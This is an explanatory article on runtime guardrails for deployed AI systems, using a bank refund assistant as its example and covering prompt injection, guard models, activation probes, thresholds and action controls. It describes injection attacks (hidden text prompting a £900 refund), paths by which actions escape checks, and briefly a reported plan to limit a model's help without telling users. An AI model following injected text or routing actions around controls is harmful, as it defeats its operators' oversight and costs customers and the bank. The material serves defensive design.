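# Runtime controls on the inputs and outputs of deployed AI systems: what they enforce, what they cannot, and how standards classify them

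## What a runtime control is and where it acts

A runtime control examines individual inputs, outputs or actions of an AI system while the system is in use, and can intervene before they take effect. Examples include a filter that withholds an answer containing a credit card number and a rule that holds a payment until an employee approves it. Engineers usually call these controls guardrails.

Runtime controls are needed because the makers of a large language model cannot list in advance what it will write for every input. The model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives, and training makes bad answers rarer without ruling them out. Companies that put such a model in front of customers, or connect it to their payment systems, therefore add software that inspects its inputs and outputs. This software consists of content checks, which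 evaluate text, images or other material entering or leaving the model, and action controls, which permit, limit or stop what the system does through tools. Tools are the functions that let the system send mail, search a database or move money.

### The path of a request

A hypothetical bank offers its customers an assistant on its website. The assistant reads documents that customers upload, answers questions about accounts and fees, and can issue refunds. A customer uploads a statement, writes that the bank charged the same £30 overdraft fee twice, and asks for a refund of one charge.

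Her message goes first to the application, the ordinary software that the bank has built around the model. The application assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will receive. The prompt starts with the system prompt, the bank's standing instructions on the assistant's tone, duties and limits. The application then adds the customer's message, the text of her statement and some passages retrieved from the bank's own files, in this case the page on overdraft fees. The model processes the whole prompt and writes a continuation.

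That continuation may be an answer or a request to use a tool, such as one that looks up the fees on this account for March. The model cannot look anything up itself, so the application reads the request, runs the query and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the security of AI agents, systems in which a model works through a task by taking actions. It distinguishes retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something outside the system. The refund tool is an execution tool. If the query returns two fees, the model writes a second tool request, for a refund of £30. The application pays the refund, and the model writes the customer a closing message.

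At every handover between these parts, other software can look at what is passing and hold it back.

| Handover | What passes | What the bank might want to stop |
|---|---|---|
| User to model | The customer's message | A request for help with forging a payslip |
| Documents to model | Uploaded and retrieved text | A statement with instructions hidden in it |
| Model to tool | The proposed tool call | A refund larger than the fee |
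| Tool to model | The tool's result | Another customer's transactions |
| Model to user | The answer | A full card number |

Suppliers list similar points where controls can act. In the documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, Microsoft names four intervention points: user input, tool call, tool response and output. *MAS-Guard* (2026), which describes a research system for single and multiple agents, adds tool registration, when the agent first receives a tool's name and description. A check belongs there too, because the model reads the description like any other text, and Kim and colleagues report attacks that work through it.

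A control's position on this path largely determines what it can be used for. In the example, only the check between the model and the tool can stop the refund before the application pays it. A filter on the final answer would examine the message about the refund after the application had already paid it.

### Prompt injection

The model receives the bank's instructions, the customer's words and a document of unknown origin as one run of text. In prompt injection, somebody exploits this by hiding instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them as if its operator or user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds invisible text telling the model to approve the application, and the model treats the text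 as a command instead of data. At the bank, the same attack would be a line of white type on an uploaded statement with an instruction to issue a £900 refund.

Kim and colleagues call the attack direct when the attacker controls part of what the user submits, and indirect when the attacker never interacts with the system but plants the text in a web page or document that the agent will later read. So the bank's customer may be the attacker, or she may have innocently uploaded an invoice that someone else prepared.

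David C's title compares prompt injection with an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as commands. Language models have no equivalent fix because they don't distinguish internally between instructions and data, and only predict the next fragment of text. Developers can train a model to prioritize its operator's instructions, or mark untrusted passages, and both measures make an attack less likely to succeed. But David C expects that prompt injection may never be fully prevented, and calls the language model an "inherently confusable" deputy. A deputy here is a program with powers that an outsider lacks but may trick it into using. He therefore advises designers to focus on limiting what the system can do if an attack succeeds.

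A check on the customer's message would protect the bank poorly, because she only asks an ordinary question about a fee. A check on the uploaded document might find the hidden line. A check that compares the proposed refund with the fee in the bank's own records would stop the £900 refund, whatever the text had led the model to write. It would also catch a statement with an altered figure, which contains no instruction for a document check to find.

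### Four conditions

A runtime control is anything that meets four conditions. It sits in the path of a live request, at a handover between user, documents, model and tools. It judges a particular case, such as this message or this refund. It can change the outcome, and it acts before that outcome takes effect. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, gives a similar description in its entry on guardrails. It describes controls placed between users, tools and models that evaluate prompts, retrieved text, outputs and actions before anyone accepts, executes or sees them.

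A filter that scans each answer for card numbers and withholds any answer that contains one is clearly a runtime control, whether it matches patterns or uses a second model to classify the answer.

A log that an analyst reads next week is not a runtime control. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires organisations that run AI systems to log system and user actions, and recommends that they search the logs for anomalies. The analyst may well find the £900 refund and recover the money, but the bank has already paid it. Usage varies, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how researchers record and trace what agents do, counts checks after execution among runtime guardrails. If software reads the same log as it fills and freezes refunds on the account within a second, it is a runtime control over the next refund,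 but not over the £900 one.

A test before release is also not a runtime control, but for a different reason. It does not act on live requests. Suppose the bank runs 5,000 sample conversations and finds ten wrongful refunds. It can cancel the launch, which is a larger intervention than any filter makes. If it launches anyway, it knows roughly how often the assistant errs, but the test will not catch the next error. A written refund policy is not a runtime control for the same reason, since it directs staff and does not act on requests.

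A model that its developer has trained to refuse certain requests is hard to classify. It sits in the path, responds to the particular request, and can change the outcome in time by refusing, but it is not separate from the thing that needs checking. The model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other output, so a hidden instruction that misleads the model can also affect whether it refuses. An outside check can fail too, but not necessarily on the same inputs. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents a tool that judges agents' actions from outside, argues that an external verifier catches mistakes the trained model still makes and can be added without retraining the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of ways to govern AI systems in use, adds that whoever fine-tunes a model (trains it further on new examples) can remove the safeguards inside it, while controls on the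 platform around it can survive. For these reasons, trained refusal is kept apart from runtime controls, and the first condition refers to handovers. A second model that reviews the first one's answers does count as a runtime control.

A single setting can determine whether a product meets a condition. For models, Microsoft lets customers choose whether to only annotate a risky item or also block it. An annotation alone has no effect unless the bank's application acts on it. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, describes a default in which the check on the user's input runs alongside the model to save time, so the model may already have run tools when the check fires. Such a check is still a control on the answer, but it may be only an alarm for the refund unless the bank selects the slower mode, in which the check finishes before the model starts.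 The same choice applies to outputs, where OpenAI gives one example that streams the answer to the user while checks run and another that validates the whole answer before showing it.

The first condition also fails more easily than it seems. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) points out that a control can evaluate only the actions that cross the point where it sits. In OpenAI's toolkit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that produces the final answer. If the bank's assistant passes refund cases to a second, specialised agent, the input check does not run on what that agent receives.

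### ETSI's wider definition of guardrails

ETSI, one of Europe's official standards bodies, defines guardrails as "predefined constraints or rules" that restrict what an AI system produces and does, so that it stays safe and dependable and follows ethical or operational guidelines. The definition does not require a guardrail to sit in the path of a request or to judge particular cases. A sentence in the system prompt that forbids investment advice therefore fits it, but is not a runtime control, because it examines nothing and the model may fail to follow it. Trained refusal arguably fits the definition as well. MITRE lists these measures separately, with one entry for guardrails, another for guidelines such as system prompts, and a third for training a model towards desired behaviour.

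ETSI recommends that developers document a system's guardrails along with its intended scope and possible failures. A supplier could correctly list three paragraphs of system prompt as guardrails, so a bank that reads "the product has guardrails" still has to ask whether any software checks a refund before the money moves.

### What a control can do

Blocking is the simplest response, and it comes in degrees. A tool check in OpenAI's toolkit can let a call proceed, skip it and send the model a message explaining why, or halt the whole run. If the check skips a call because the refund exceeds the fee, the assistant can use the message to correct itself and propose the right sum.

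Redaction removes the offending part and lets the rest through, as when the bank masks all but the last four digits of a card number. Rewriting replaces the content. Kim and colleagues describe input checks that remove the malicious part of a text before the text reaches the model, and others that force the input into a fixed structure, which leaves less room for an attack. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, the documentation of another agent-building toolkit, lists a retry as a possible response.

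A control can also limit how much a user can do or receive. MITRE recommends capping the number and rate of requests from each user. These caps slow down anyone who needs many attempts to find a weakness, but they do little against an attack that needs only a few. The bank might similarly cap the refunds that one account can receive in a month.

Finally, a control can send the case to a person. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of a support agent that cancels orders. When the model requests a cancellation, the system records a pending approval instead of executing the call. The application can save the state of the run and resume it after a decision. For security work, OpenAI also advises that the system refuse the action if the review times out. The reviewer is the weak point. Kim and colleagues warn that frequent prompts tire people out, and that users without security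 knowledge may approve risky actions blindly or be alarmed by harmless ones.

### Errors and the people who bear them

A control produces a false positive when it blocks a permitted item and a false negative when it passes a forbidden one. For example, a filter for violent content produces a false positive if it blocks a customer's message saying that a former partner threatened her and took her card, when she badly needs the bank's help. Microsoft treats blocked legitimate content as a routine problem and suggests trying a different severity threshold. Moving a threshold usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Kim and colleagues attribute false positives in part to inaccurate detectors, but more to unclear boundaries between safe and unsafe content. A customer's claim that a member of staff promised to waive her fee, for instance, may be true or an attempt at manipulation,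 and two experienced employees could disagree about which.

These errors affect three parties. The developer creates or adapts the model. The deployer, which ETSI calls the system operator, builds it into a service and keeps it running. The user works with that service. One organisation can hold more than one role, so a bank that fine-tunes its own model is both a developer and a deployer. Ansari stresses that the roles usually fall to different parties and that any of them may be the adversary. For example, a user can attempt prompt injection, and a deployer can lie about which model it is running.

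A false negative can expose a customer's account details to a stranger, and a false positive leaves her without help. The bank pays the wrongful refunds, is responsible for the leaks, and loses customers whom its filters wrongly turn away. The developer faces a wider risk because many deployers may rely on the same model, so a weakness in it, or an overcautious check that the developer applies to all of them, affects every service. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can check the text that passes through them, but it normally has no list of the bank's fees and does not operate the refund tool. The bank has the list and operates the tool, so it should build the check that matters most for the refund.

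## How content checks decide

A content check takes text and returns a verdict or a score, which the application uses to decide whether to pass the text, block it or handle it in some other way. Checks differ mainly in how much of the text's meaning they can take into account and how much computation they need. A search for a pattern of digits takes microseconds. A second language model that reviews every exchange could double the cost of the service if it is about as capable as the model it reviews (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*).

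### Fixed rules and format validation

The simplest check is a rule that a programmer writes by hand. To keep card numbers out of its assistant's answers, the bank can search each answer for runs of 13 to 19 digits and apply the checksum that card issuers build into their numbers. The software doubles every second digit, counting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. If the total is divisible by 10, the number may be a card number. Only about one random number in ten passes this test, so the checksum removes most false alarms from order references. The rule always gives the same result for the same text, but it works on characters alone, so it misses a card number written out in words.

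Format validation applies the same idea to structure. The bank can require the model to write each refund request as a record containing an account number, an amount and a reason from a fixed list. A parser rejects any record with a missing field or an unlisted reason, and the application prompts the model again. However, a request for £900 is as well formed as one for £30, so the parser cannot determine whether the bank owes the money.

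Fixed rules work less well when the bank wants to forbid a meaning rather than particular words. A list of violent words would block a customer who reports that a former partner threatened her. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that the ride-hailing company Uber runs around its customer-facing agents. According to the paper, rule-based checks provide deterministic enforcement, but they are hard to extend across many different agents and often fail where the context matters.

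### Detectors of personal data

A detector of personal data combines several recognisers. Patterns with checksums find identifiers with a fixed format, such as card numbers and international bank account numbers. Names and addresses have no fixed format, so a small trained model labels each word as part of a person's name, a place, an organisation or none of these. The detector then uses nearby words to adjust the result, since eight digits are probably an account number if they follow the words "account number" but probably not if they follow "order". It returns the position, type and score of each item, so the application can mask that item without changing the rest of the answer. The whole process typically takes milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

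The detector cannot determine whether the reader is entitled to the data. If a bank's assistant writes that statements go to 14 Mill Lane, the sentence is a leak unless the address is the customer's own. The bank has to compare the address with its records to find out. If it masks every address instead, it produces a false positive whenever a customer asks where her statements go.

### Trained classifiers and guard models

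Developers train a classifier from examples instead of writing its rule themselves. They label texts as permitted or forbidden, then adjust a model until its output, a number between 0 and 1, is high for forbidden texts and low for permitted ones. A guard model is a classifier built from a language model, so it can already handle varied wording and context before this training.

Meta's Llama Guard, which set the pattern in December 2023, takes a list of risk categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's reply. It outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by a category. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the probability of "unsafe" can serve as the score. Google's ShieldGemma (2024) takes a written policy along with the text and computes its score from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as answers to whether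 the text violates that policy. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails (2023) is a toolkit rather than a classifier. Developers use it to describe how a conversation may run and to attach checks of any kind to the input, the retrieved passages and the output.

Current successors include Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian 4.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, published by Artificial Analysis in partnership with NVIDIA, compares all four. Granite Guardian and gpt-oss-safeguard accept a policy that the deployer writes, so the bank could permit general questions about mortgages, forbid recommendations of particular shares, and later change these rules without retraining the model.

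Forbidden and permitted texts often share a subject and vocabulary, which makes the boundary between them hard to learn. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a nurse who asks about overdose thresholds. According to the paper, whether an answer is harmful depends on its purpose and on how specific and usable its details are. A guard model that has learned only the vocabulary flags "crack" in a message about a pastry. The usual remedy is to train on many examples from both sides of the boundary.

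Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, generates such examples from written rules. The method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a constitution, a plain-language list of permitted and restricted categories. The one for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry but not purifying restricted chemicals. A language model that has not been trained to refuse then writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic translates and paraphrases this material to widen its range, and adds machine-written imitations of known attacks. It then fine-tunes an input classifier and an output classifier on this data and a pool of ordinary harmless text. If a new danger appears, the developer edits the constitution and generates new data. Leaving out the permitted categories makes the classifier block too much.

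### A second model as judge

A general-purpose language model can also check content without special training. The application sends it a description of what is allowed, followed by the text to check, and parses the verdict.

Pal and colleagues compared the judge with three other designs before choosing it for Uber. The fastest was a similarity search, which classifies a new request according to the stored examples closest to it. However, somebody had to maintain a collection of examples for every agent, and the search did poorly on requests unlike any stored one. A fine-tuned classifier did well on the agents in its training data and worse on others. A hybrid, which passed only the uncertain cases from the similarity search to a language model, was accurate, but Uber would have had to run two systems. With a judge, only the written description has to be updated when an agent's duties change.

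The judge delays every request and every answer, so Pal and colleagues wanted verdicts in under 100 milliseconds. Models accessed through OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs could not consistently meet that limit because of network and serving time. The team instead ran an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on Uber's own infrastructure. It has about 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token (a word or word fragment). Its median response time was 95 milliseconds. The smallest model they tried was a little faster but rejected a third to a half of legitimate requests.

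The description can list what the agent may do (an allowlist), what it may not do (a blocklist), or both. In a test that included a banking assistant, a blocklist alone let through most requests that were harmless but outside the agent's job, such as a travel question. An allowlist caught most of them. Adding the blocklist to the allowlist roughly doubled the number of wrongful blocks and lowered overall accuracy. The test covered assistants with a narrow purpose, and a general chatbot has no comparable list of permitted subjects.

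A judge is as vulnerable to prompt injection as the model it protects because it also processes untrusted text. The policy Artificial Analysis wrote for gpt-oss-safeguard therefore includes a rule against following instructions inside the message.

### Classifiers that read the model's activations

The cheapest learned check reuses computation that the main model has already done. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, from which the later layers work out what comes next. These numbers carry information about the subject and apparent purpose of the text. A linear probe is a very small classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products, and converts the sum into a score:

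p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ the function 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. Training determines w and b.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's successor to the 2025 system, calculates how much computation is needed to monitor an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. A probe on all the model's layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

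Google DeepMind runs probes on user-facing versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues report that long prompts make this difficult. A Gemini prompt can contain a million tokens, and the probe has to combine its per-token scores into one. Averaging them all hides one forbidden sentence in a large body of harmless code. Taking the maximum preserves the sentence's high score, but any of a million harmless tokens could then trigger the check. The probe they selected takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average as the prompt's score.

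Only someone who runs the main model can read its activations, so a bank that uses a model through the developer's interface cannot add its own probe. The developer has to train a new probe for each new model, because the activations of different models do not correspond.

### Input, output or both

An input check can run before the main model starts, which avoids generating an answer to a request that the bank will refuse. It can also run alongside the model, as in OpenAI's default and in the system that *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes. But an input check examines only the request. Lenin and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks a harmless question about the toxicity of pesticides and the model, several paragraphs into its answer, gives instructions for making a pesticide.

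An output check examines the text the customer will read, regardless of what led the model to write it. It would catch the pesticide answer. It also lets the model safely answer a doubtful question that an input check might have refused. However, it runs only after the service has paid to generate at least part of the answer, and an answer can be hard to judge without the question. For example, a reply that begins "Sure, here is the recipe" could be harmful or harmless, depending on what the user asked for.

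Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer added, using a sample of prompts from people whom Anthropic had paid to get past its safeguards. With trained refusal alone, about 14% of the prompts obtained a substantial harmful answer. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Both classifiers were set very strictly, and the system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version with the same rules refused less than 2%.

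One model can serve as both layers. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two separate models with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first, then checks the answer alongside the prompt as the answer is generated. It used about 50% more computation than the pair, mainly because the model checking the outputs was larger, and in tests it let through fewer serious attacks per attempt.

Giving a check the prompt can also cause errors. When Lenin and colleagues tested their first guard model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, it judged both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. It was mostly reacting to the prompt, because about 98% of the unsafe answers in its training data were harmful from the first token and it could do well without using the answer. They retrained the model with 106,043 added examples built around such errors, in which about half of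 the unsafe answers start harmlessly and turn harmful later. They then averaged the weights of the original and retrained models, which produced a guard with 38% fewer false positives.

### Checking an answer while the user reads it

Most chat services stream their answers, showing each word as the model writes it. An output check that needs the complete answer therefore runs after the customer has seen the text, unless the application delays the answer until the check is done. Alternatively, a check can score the answer token by token and stop the stream when the score is too high.

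Lenin and colleagues point out that scoring an answer as it streams adds two errors to the usual false positives and false negatives. The check may stop an answer that would have stayed harmless, or it may stop a harmful one only after the user has seen the harmful part. Both errors occur because, as *FreoStream* (2026) describes, the check has no access to tokens the model has not yet generated. For example, an answer that begins "Fraudsters usually start by" may go on to warn about fraud or to explain how to commit it.

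This also complicates training. If an answer opens with three harmless sentences and ends in forbidden instructions, its label covers the whole answer, even though many harmless answers begin the same way. Sharma and colleagues trained their output classifier to predict the whole answer's label from each partial answer. Cunningham and colleagues changed their training so that it didn't penalize their probes for rating the opening harmless. Lenin and colleagues mark the point where the harm starts and label only the text from there onward as unsafe.

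The check also needs a rule for when to stop the stream, because scores vary from token to token. HaloGuard stops if a single token scores at least 0.975, or if two tokens in a row score at least 0.70. If five successive tokens score 0.20, 0.74, 0.31, 0.76 and 0.81, the stream stops at the fifth, because the fourth and fifth are the first two in a row to reach 0.70. Requiring a longer run of high scores would produce fewer false alarms, but it could never stop a harmful answer of two or three tokens. Such answers are rare in most test sets, so the failure would barely affect average results.

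Once a streaming check stops an answer, it cannot reverse the decision, so *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts an answer as unsafe if the check flags any part of it. This makes false alarms more likely in longer answers. If a check wrongly flags one token in 100,000, and its errors are independent, it stops about 0.5% of harmless 500-token answers. Scores for neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but the check must still be far more reliable per token than per answer. Cunningham and colleagues reduce isolated spikes by averaging scores over 16 tokens in training and using a running average in operation. *SentGuard* (2026) checks whole sentences instead, and in its tests this detected unsafe answers earlier than checking single tokens or complete responses.

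Checking every token is practical with a small model. Lenin and colleagues report 0.37 milliseconds per token for each answer when one data-centre GPU handles 64 answers at once. A check also depends on the software that stops a flagged answer from reaching the screen. In Anthropic's test, one participant appeared to have defeated the classifiers in all cases, but the cause was a fault in the surrounding software, which delivered up to 128 more tokens, roughly a hundred words, after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

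### Setting the threshold

A score becomes a decision when the application compares it with a threshold. Let p be the probability that an item is forbidden, B the cost of blocking a permitted item, and M the cost of missing a forbidden one. Blocking is a mistake only if the item is permitted, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × B. Passing is a mistake only if the item is forbidden, so its expected cost is p × M. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice when

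p × M > (1 − p) × B, or equivalently p / (1 − p) > B / M.

If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50%. If a wrong block costs the bank £1 in a customer's wasted time and a miss costs £1,000, the ratio B/M is 1 to 1,000. The bank should then block whenever p exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, which includes an item that is 99.8% likely to be innocent.

The formula requires the actual probability that an item is forbidden, and a classifier's score often differs from it. Forbidden items are usually much more common in training data than in live traffic. Suppose a classifier's scores are accurate on a set that is half forbidden items, and it gives an item 0.98, or odds of 49 to 1. If only one live request in 10,000 is forbidden, the odds fall to about 49 to 10,000, a probability of about 0.5%. The bank should still block the item if the cost ratio is 1 to 1,000, where the threshold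 is about 0.1%, but not if the ratio is 1 to 100, where the threshold is about 1%.

Developers usually avoid this conversion by choosing the threshold from measured results. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks while keeping wrong blocks under fixed limits, such as an increase of half a percentage point on a public set of longer conversations.

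Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the lowest weighted sum of error rates, weighting the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. Even with this weighting, a single missed attack counts for more than a single wrong block, because ordinary prompts vastly outnumber attacks. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a percentage point of false positives affects about 10,000 times as many requests as a percentage point of misses. Each miss then counts about 1,000 times as much as each wrong block, the same ratio as at the bank.

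The harm done by a wrong block depends partly on what happens to the user afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that requests that trigger Claude Fable 5's biology classifiers go to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. A biologist with a legitimate question gets a weaker answer instead of none, which lowers B and justifies a lower threshold. Anthropic accepted that these classifiers would catch legitimate work, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The burden was still large enough that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

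If users can't detect a fallback, they may rely on a poor answer without knowing it is poor. Anthropic had planned, without telling users, to limit Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models. Willison recounts in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that the company made the change of model visible after an outcry. A developer can also set different limits for different users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one model in two forms with different levels of safeguards, with Fable as the form for general use.

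### Rare items and a second check

When forbidden items are rare, most of what a good check flags is permitted. Suppose the bank's assistant receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are forbidden, and a check catches 95% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It flags 95 forbidden requests and about 5,000 permitted ones, so only 1.9% of the flagged requests are forbidden. If the bank blocked every flagged request, it would block about 53 permitted requests for each forbidden one.

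The bank can instead send flagged requests to a slower, more careful check. Suppose this second check also flags 95% of the forbidden requests that reach it and only 2% of the permitted ones.

| | Forbidden | Permitted | Share forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the first check | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Still flagged after the second check | about 90 | about 100 | 47% |

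About 190 requests remain flagged after the careful check, and nearly half of them are forbidden. The careful check runs on only 0.5% of the traffic, so it can use a lot of resources on each request. It wrongly clears about five forbidden requests, and it never receives the five that the first check missed.

Whether the second check is worthwhile depends on how much worse a miss is than a wrong block. The check prevents about 4,900 wrong blocks and adds about five misses. If a miss is as bad as 100 wrong blocks, the check reduces the total harm from errors from the equivalent of about 5,500 wrong blocks to about 1,100. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 wrong blocks, the total is about 10,000 with or without the check, because about 0.1% of the requests it clears are forbidden, which is the threshold the formula gives for that ratio. A bank that considers a miss even worse than that would do better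 to block everything the first check flags, or to find a better second check.

Anthropic's production system works in two stages. A probe monitors every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a separate classifier, and the final score combines the two, with slightly more weight on the probe. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on live traffic for a month without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The second-stage classifier takes more computation than the probe, but it runs so seldom that the system needs about one-fortieth of the computation of the exchange classifier. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the probe's score. They pass prompts that score below the lower one, block those above the upper one, and send the rest to a Gemini model to judge.

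The example assumes that the second check is right about 95% of the forbidden requests that reach it and 98% of the permitted ones. Those requests are hard to judge, since each has already looked suspicious once, and a second check with similar training may be wrong about the same ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did, and that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. A bank that buys two guard models with similar training data may gain less than the multiplication suggests.

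### When the check is unavailable

A check can crash, exceed its time limit, or return something the application cannot parse. The check fails open if the application then lets the item through, and fails closed if the application blocks it. If the developer does not specify which should happen, the result depends on how the code handles errors.

The threshold formula also applies when the check is down. The best estimate of p is then the share of forbidden items in all traffic, which at the bank is 0.01%. That is below the 0.1% threshold that applies when a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong block, so the bank should fail open. If its million requests arrive evenly over a day and the check is down for ten minutes, failing closed blocks about 7,000 legitimate requests to stop, on average, fewer than one forbidden request. The bank should fail closed only if a miss is more than about 10,000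 times as bad as a wrong block.

This holds only if the check's failure is unrelated to the requests. When a check handles thousands of requests normally and fails on one, the failure is some evidence that the request is unusual, and 0.01% is probably too low an estimate of the chance that it is forbidden. The estimate is probably also too low during a long outage that people notice and exploit. If the share of forbidden requests rises above one in a thousand, failing closed does less expected harm than failing open, with the two kinds of error weighted as before.

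The bank can also make different choices for different parts of the service. If the guard model goes down, the pattern search for card numbers can keep running, because it needs no other server. With that search in place, the assistant could keep answering questions about fees, while the application holds every refund until the guard model is running again or an employee approves the refund.

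## Controls on what an AI system does

To guard against wrongful refunds, the bank can run a classifier on the customer's message to estimate how likely the claim is to be fraudulent, or it can require an employee to approve any refund above £50 before it runs. The classifier is a content check, and its result depends on how the customer words her claim. The approval rule is an action control. It checks only whether the amount in the tool call is above £50, so its result is the same whether the model proposed the refund because of an honest complaint, a lie or text hidden in a statement.

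The rule blocks every refund above £50 until an employee approves it, but it doesn't detect fraud. It allows a false £45 claim and delays a legitimate £200 refund. The bank benefits from using both the rule and the classifier. Suppose fraudsters make 400 claims a month for £900 each, and the classifier misses 5% of them. Without the rule, the bank loses 20 × £900 = £18,000. With it, an employee examines those 20 claims before the bank pays. If the fraudsters switch to £50 claims to avoid review, the bank loses 20 × £50 = £1,000, provided each fraudster gets only one refund.

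### The reference monitor

Operating system designers faced a similar problem, because shared computers had to run programs that nobody had checked. In 1972 James Anderson proposed the reference monitor in the *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. This component examines every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another resource, and permits only what the rules allow. Anderson required that the system invoke it on every attempt, that nobody be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely. For an AI agent, the unchecked program is the model together with whatever text it has read, and the resources are its tools.

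The refund rule is always invoked only if every refund has to go through the refund tool. Suppose the bank also lets the assistant run short programs to calculate interest, and those programs can open network connections. A program could then send a refund directly to the payment system, and a check inside the refund tool would never run. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) adds that a single agent action may affect several tools, other agents and outside services, so a check on the first call may not cover the later effects.

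A limit written into the system prompt is easy to bypass, because a hidden instruction can lead the model to ignore it. A limit in a settings file that the agent can edit is not much better. The bank should keep both the rule and the payment system's password in software that the model cannot change. Zhou and Zhang describe designs in which an intermediary holds the credentials and executes only the operation that the user approved. A language model that judges tool calls is harder to protect. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) propose a panel of such judges to review changes to cloud systems, and list injected instructions among the threats to the panel.

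The £50 rule is also small enough to verify. A programmer can read all of it and test it with £49.99, £50.01, a negative amount and a sum in euros. Nobody can examine a guard model with 4 billion parameters that way. But the rule depends on an accurate description of the tool. If a developer later changes the refund tool so that it adds interest to the requested amount, the rule will compare the wrong number with 50. Zhou and Zhang suggest giving each tool an explicit list of what it may read, send and change, which developers would have to update along with the tool.

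### Which actions are checked at all

Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to measure how far real controls meet the requirement that they always be invoked. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a call to a tool on another server, a new process, or a job that a scheduler runs later. They then identified eight designs, from no control to a control in the operating system's kernel, the core that handles every program's access to files and the network. For each design, they worked out which paths the control would check.

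| Position of the control | Paths it always checks, out of 15 | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway in front of tool servers reached over HTTP | 1 | Content of the tool call |
| Gateway in front of all tool servers, with direct network access blocked | 3 | Content of the tool call |
| The agent software's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

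To test this analysis, Toyoda and colleagues ran 15 fixed actions on real deployments of two agent programs, Pi and OpenClaw. The controls included Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, the open-source agentgateway and ActPlane, which works in the kernel. No language model chose the actions, so every run was the same, and a separate kernel sensor recorded what happened.

Together, Pi's permission system and Microsoft's gateway checked only the seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which wrote files, started processes, accessed credentials or opened network connections directly, took effect unchecked. ActPlane checked seven of those eight actions and stopped one, but it missed the eighth, a network message, and all seven tool calls. A kernel control can reach 13 paths only if its developer has attached it to the right events, and ActPlane's developer had not covered all of those events.

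The designs that check the most paths have the least information about each action. A kernel control can record that a program opened a connection to the payment system, but it doesn't receive the amount, so it cannot enforce the £50 rule. A gateway receives the amount but misses refunds that take another route. The best place for the rule is probably the payment system, since every refund has to pass through it.

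The 15 test actions used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table is based on analysis, not measurement. Guardscope measures only whether a control examined an action, so it would not detect a badly written rule that examines every refund and approves them all.

### Least privilege and parameter limits

Under the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, each program gets only the permissions its job requires. The bank's assistant needs to read one customer's account and refund fees to it. If it has no tool for transferring money to other accounts, a hidden instruction cannot make it do so.

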